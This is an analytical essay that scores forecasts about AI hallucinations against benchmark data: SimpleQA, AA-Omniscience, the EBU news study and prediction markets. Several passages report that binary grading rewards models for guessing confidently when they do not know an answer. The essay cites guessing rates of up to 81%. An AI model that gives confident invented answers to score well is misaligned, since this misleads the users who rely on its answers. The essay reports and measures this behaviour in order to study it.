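*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) traced the earlier failure to the training algorithm. The algorithm samples several replies to the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, and divides the result by the spread of the scores. If half the replies in a group are wrong and half are abstentions, the wrong ones end up at −1 and the abstentions at +1, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. Most groups contained only one or two kinds of outcome, so the size of the penalty hardly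 ever affected training.

He and colleagues removed the division, and reduced the largest rewards and penalties as training went on so that they did not outweigh the rest. The model then followed its instructions much better. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its average abstention rate over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. On competition mathematics, the number of wrong answers fell much faster than the number of right ones, which is the purpose of the remedy.

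These experiments show that training a model directly with the penalty can change it. The proposal also depends on developers choosing to train this way in response to new scoring on public leaderboards, which the experiments do not test.

The other main objection is that grading cannot supply missing knowledge. Kalai and colleagues don't claim that it can, and they add that search doesn't fully solve the problem either, because binary grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful. In principle, a model that lacks the knowledge can abstain. He and colleagues found this difficult in practice on a checked version of SimpleQA, where their small model could answer only about 5% of the questions. Its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for a model trained with ordinary binary rewards. A score that penalizes wrong answers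 improved from −0.213 to −0.107, which suggests that the new training made the model answer fewer questions but hardly helped it identify the ones it knew.

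## Measured error rates and the scoring of the forecast

Any score for Suleyman's forecast depends on how the scorer treats abstentions, which can make a large difference. In OpenAI's September 2025 announcement, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75%, and abstained on 1%. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%.

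| Model | Wrong, of all questions (error rate) | Wrong, of questions attempted | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly (guessing rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 26% | 54% | 33% |

The newer model got slightly fewer questions right than o4-mini, so its whole improvement came from abstaining. It made about a third as many mistakes, but 54% of the answers it did give were wrong, which is not much better than o4-mini's 76%.

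Two models that know the same amount can also have very different hallucination rates. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models on entities from a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Gemma hallucinated on 58.67% of them and Llama on 30%, because Llama abstained far more often. Frequent abstention also makes a model less useful. GPT-5 mini declined to answer about half of the questions.

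### Hard factual questions

In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced a harder test of what models know. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The firm used an automated agent to write the questions from authoritative sources, aiming for facts that only an expert would know. It then tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough. The models had no search or other tools and were told to answer only if they were confident. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the answers.

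The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an abstention counts as zero. OpenAI had proposed this kind of grading two months earlier. Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, which is what a program would score by replying "I don't know" to every question.

The firm also publishes the guessing rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. GPT-5's rate was 81%. It was right on 39% of the questions and gave a wrong answer to 81% of the other 61%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all the questions, not 81%. By the same arithmetic, an index score of 48 and a guessing rate of 50% imply that Claude Opus 5.5 was right on about 65% of the questions and wrong on about 17%.

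| Model | Tested | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026, before the update | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026, version 1.1 | 65% | 17% | 50% |
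| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026, version 1.1 | 58% | 4–5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026, version 1.1 | 48% | 2% | 4% |

All four models from November 2025 were wrong on more than 20% of the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest error rate of the four, but it was still wrong more often than it was right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the next model to lead the index, did no better on error rate. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that it scored 13 on the index, well ahead of the rest, and that its accuracy was 14 points above Grok 4's. These figures imply that it was right on about 53% of the questions and wrong on about 40%.

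A year later, the leading models' guessing rates differed widely. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both of which OpenAI released in November 2026.

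Google's results are the most striking. Gemini 4 Argon was right slightly less often than Gemini 3 Pro, but it was wrong on about 2% of the questions, down from about 40%. Google had updated the test in between, so the comparison is rough, but a change in difficulty could hardly explain so large a drop. The model mostly stopped guessing, without any obvious gain in knowledge. This is good evidence for OpenAI's claim that a model can avoid most hallucinations by abstaining.

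The guessing rate did not fall steadily across the industry, however. When Google moved from Argon to Carbon, accuracy rose by 10 points, but the guessing rate also rose. OpenAI's guessing rate rose from 50% to 59% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies seem to differ on how often a model should guess.

A model that knows very little can also have a low guessing rate. On the leaderboard for the previous version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, had an index score of 43, so it must have been wrong on about 24% of the questions.

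These percentages are a poor guide to everyday use. The designers picked questions that models found hard, which partly determined the error rate. Most people ask easier questions, and many have web search turned on. But few people tell a chatbot to answer only if it is confident, and without that instruction the models would probably guess more.

Models look much more reliable on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often a model gets easy questions right on every attempt. The best model did so on 92.4% of the questions. The remaining 7.6% is not a hallucination rate, because a failure may be an arithmetic error rather than an invented fact.

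### Assistants answering news questions

AA-Omniscience tests a model without tools, but Suleyman may have been thinking of products. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test four products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot, which is made by Suleyman's employer, Microsoft. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers to news questions in 14 languages. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether each answer separated opinion from fact.

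The EBU (2025) reported in October that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and 20% had major accuracy issues. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The results were somewhat better than in a BBC study earlier that year.

The 20% figure matches the threshold that Marcus attributed to Suleyman, but it measures something different. It includes outdated information as well as invented details, and it counts whole answers. A long answer about politics has many more chances to contain a mistake than a date or a name. If a typical answer made ten factual claims, one in five answers could have a major error even if only about 2% of the claims were wrong.

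News is probably harder than most subjects, because the facts are recent and can change within hours. The journalists who judged the answers worked for organizations that compete with these products for an audience, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that they marked unfairly. Neither this study nor AA-Omniscience covers summaries of a document that the user supplies, a common use that is easier in principle because the document contains the facts.

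### Scoring the forecast

The prediction that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025" was wrong in the ordinary sense of the words, whether the deadline was the beginning or the end of the year. At the beginning of 2025, Suleyman was still calling hallucinations a critical blocker, and the BBC's first study found more errors than the October study did. Near the end of the year, a fifth of news answers had major accuracy issues, which is too many to say that hallucinations had been largely eliminated. OpenAI agreed in September, when Kalai and colleagues called hallucinations "a fundamental challenge for all large language models".

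The same announcement contains the best evidence for Suleyman. It reports that on simple tests such as SimpleQA "some models achieve near 100% accuracy and thereby eliminate hallucinations". It doesn't name these models or explain how they did it, but they seem most likely to have used web search, given how poorly the two small OpenAI models scored. If so, by September 2025 a product with search could nearly eliminate errors on short questions whose answers are easy to look up. Suleyman's forecast was not limited to such questions.

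The Metaculus question about a fivefold reduction from GPT-4 had a clearer standard, and the answer was No. According to Metaculus, 65 people made forecasts, and they ended up giving Yes a 10% chance after being much more hopeful earlier. Metaculus's baseline score is zero for a forecaster who always says 50%. The community scored −85.7, about what a constant forecast of 72% would have earned. So in 2023 Suleyman's optimism may not have been unusual even among people who make forecasts as a hobby.

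The No result is less informative than it looks because it covers only OpenAI and its deadline, the end of June 2025, fell a few weeks before the release of GPT-5. It also doesn't settle whether the version of the forecast that Marcus reported came true, since a fivefold reduction is a stricter requirement than the 20% threshold.

On Manifold, a prediction site where people bet with play money, users could bet on *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* The creator started the market in response to Bender's remark that the problem "isn't fixable", and promised to judge the outcome at the end of the year. In the comments, the creator offered two very different standards. A reputable report of a 95% reduction would be enough for Yes, but the market would resolve No if the creator could copy a prompt and get a hallucination. The creator called the second standard "a tough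 bar". Another user asked what the reduction would be measured against, a question Suleyman had left open.

The market's price was once about 33% and later fell to 8%. Searches did not turn up its final resolution, so it is evidence only of what traders expected. Traders were more hopeful about the longer term, putting the same creator's follow-up, Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, at 40%.

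Suleyman has the best chance under the 20% version. He would have lost on hard questions without search, since even Claude 4.5 Haiku had an error rate above 20% in November 2025. On news questions, the four assistants were almost exactly at 20%. No good measurement exists for the ordinary questions people ask chatbots, but the error rate was probably well below 20% by the end of 2025, because both of these tests were harder than normal use. A judge who let him use a product with search and a fair sample of everyday questions would probably have awarded him the $25,000. Crovitz records that Marcus thought this standard far too weak, and Marcus seems right.

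The outcome of the bet would have depended heavily on its wording. In October 2026, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 gave wrong answers to about 17% of all the AA-Omniscience questions, about 21% of those it attempted, and 50% of those it did not answer correctly. Suleyman would win the bet on the first figure and lose it on the other two.

Suleyman's revised forecast, that within a year AI would be at least as reliable as a search engine on "most topics", is the hardest to score because neither AA-Omniscience nor the EBU study tested a search engine on the same questions. For news, the sourcing results count against him. Almost a third of the assistants' answers had serious problems with attribution, whereas a search engine's link leads to the page it names, even if that page is bad. But news is only one topic, and he might be right about others, such as cooking or school chemistry.

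The EBU's press release also cites the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, which found that 7% of people who get news online used AI assistants for it, as did 15% of those under 25. These people evidently found the assistants useful, which fits Suleyman's prediction that there would be less "fussing". But their use of the assistants is little evidence of reliability, because people can trust a source that doesn't deserve it.

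### Marcus's scoring of his own predictions

Searches found no post in which Marcus scores Suleyman's forecast by name, and no comment from Suleyman on how it turned out. But Marcus has often written about whether hallucinations have gone away. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, he granted that they "may have declined, but they certainly haven't vanished". His main example was a conversation in which ChatGPT invented a film review and then an embarrassing episode in the career of the British critic Mark Kermode. One conversation is enough to show that hallucinations still happen, but not to measure how common they are.

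In December 2025 Marcus reviewed his predictions for the year. He wrote that GPT-5 "was underwhelming, and didn't solve hallucinations", and that language models "still aren't reliable". By his count, 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions had proved correct.

One of the 17 predictions was that hallucinations would "continue to haunt generative AI". This came true on any natural reading. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) describes several cases from a few weeks that spring. A report from the US health department cited studies that don't exist, and experts found signs that someone had used OpenAI's tools. The *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list with real authors and invented books. Damien Charlotin, who tracks court decisions in which lawyers relied on hallucinated material, recorded more than 30 in May alone.

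But Marcus's prediction would have been very hard to get wrong, because he gave no error rate, test or number of incidents. Embarrassing cases also become more common as more people use AI, even if the models improve. If the error rate fell to a fifth while use grew tenfold, there would be twice as many errors, and newspapers would have more of them to report. The prediction would have failed only if hallucinations had almost disappeared, which very few people expected within twelve months. It would have come true even if Suleyman had easily met the 20% threshold.

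The total of 16 is less impressive for the same reason. In the original list, Marcus used the phrase "continue to haunt generative AI" for three separate predictions, about unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors. These overlap so much that all three were likely to succeed or fail together. He was more exact elsewhere in the list, predicting that no system would solve more than four of the Marcus-Brundage tasks by the end of the year and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. He also deserves credit for publishing the list in advance, and for admitting in it that he had been "flat out wrong about investors".

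Outside assessments of Marcus's record are not much help. On the page for Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, the market's creator called Marcus's grading of his 2024 predictions "somewhat debatable" and planned to go by general consensus instead. In March 2026 Dave Goldblatt published the Marcus AI Claims Dataset, which gives verdicts on 2,218 claims. Language models produced all the verdicts, and no person checked them.

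Goldblatt defended the project in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces. He said the results of his two procedures, one using Claude and one using ChatGPT, agreed on the clearest groups of claims, such as those about security weaknesses, but not on borderline cases. He acknowledged that it was circular to have a language model score claims about language models, and invited readers to check any verdict that looked wrong. One commenter refused, asking why anyone should correct work that its author had not checked.

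Another commenter said that Marcus makes "obvious incontestable claims" about AI's mistakes and connects them to much larger predictions that nobody can test. That is too harsh if applied to everything he writes, since his bet with Brundage has definite terms and a deadline. But the comment does identify a weakness in the dataset, which appears to score each claim separately. A critic can be right hundreds of times that language models make things up and still be wrong about what follows from it, and a count of correct claims would not show this.
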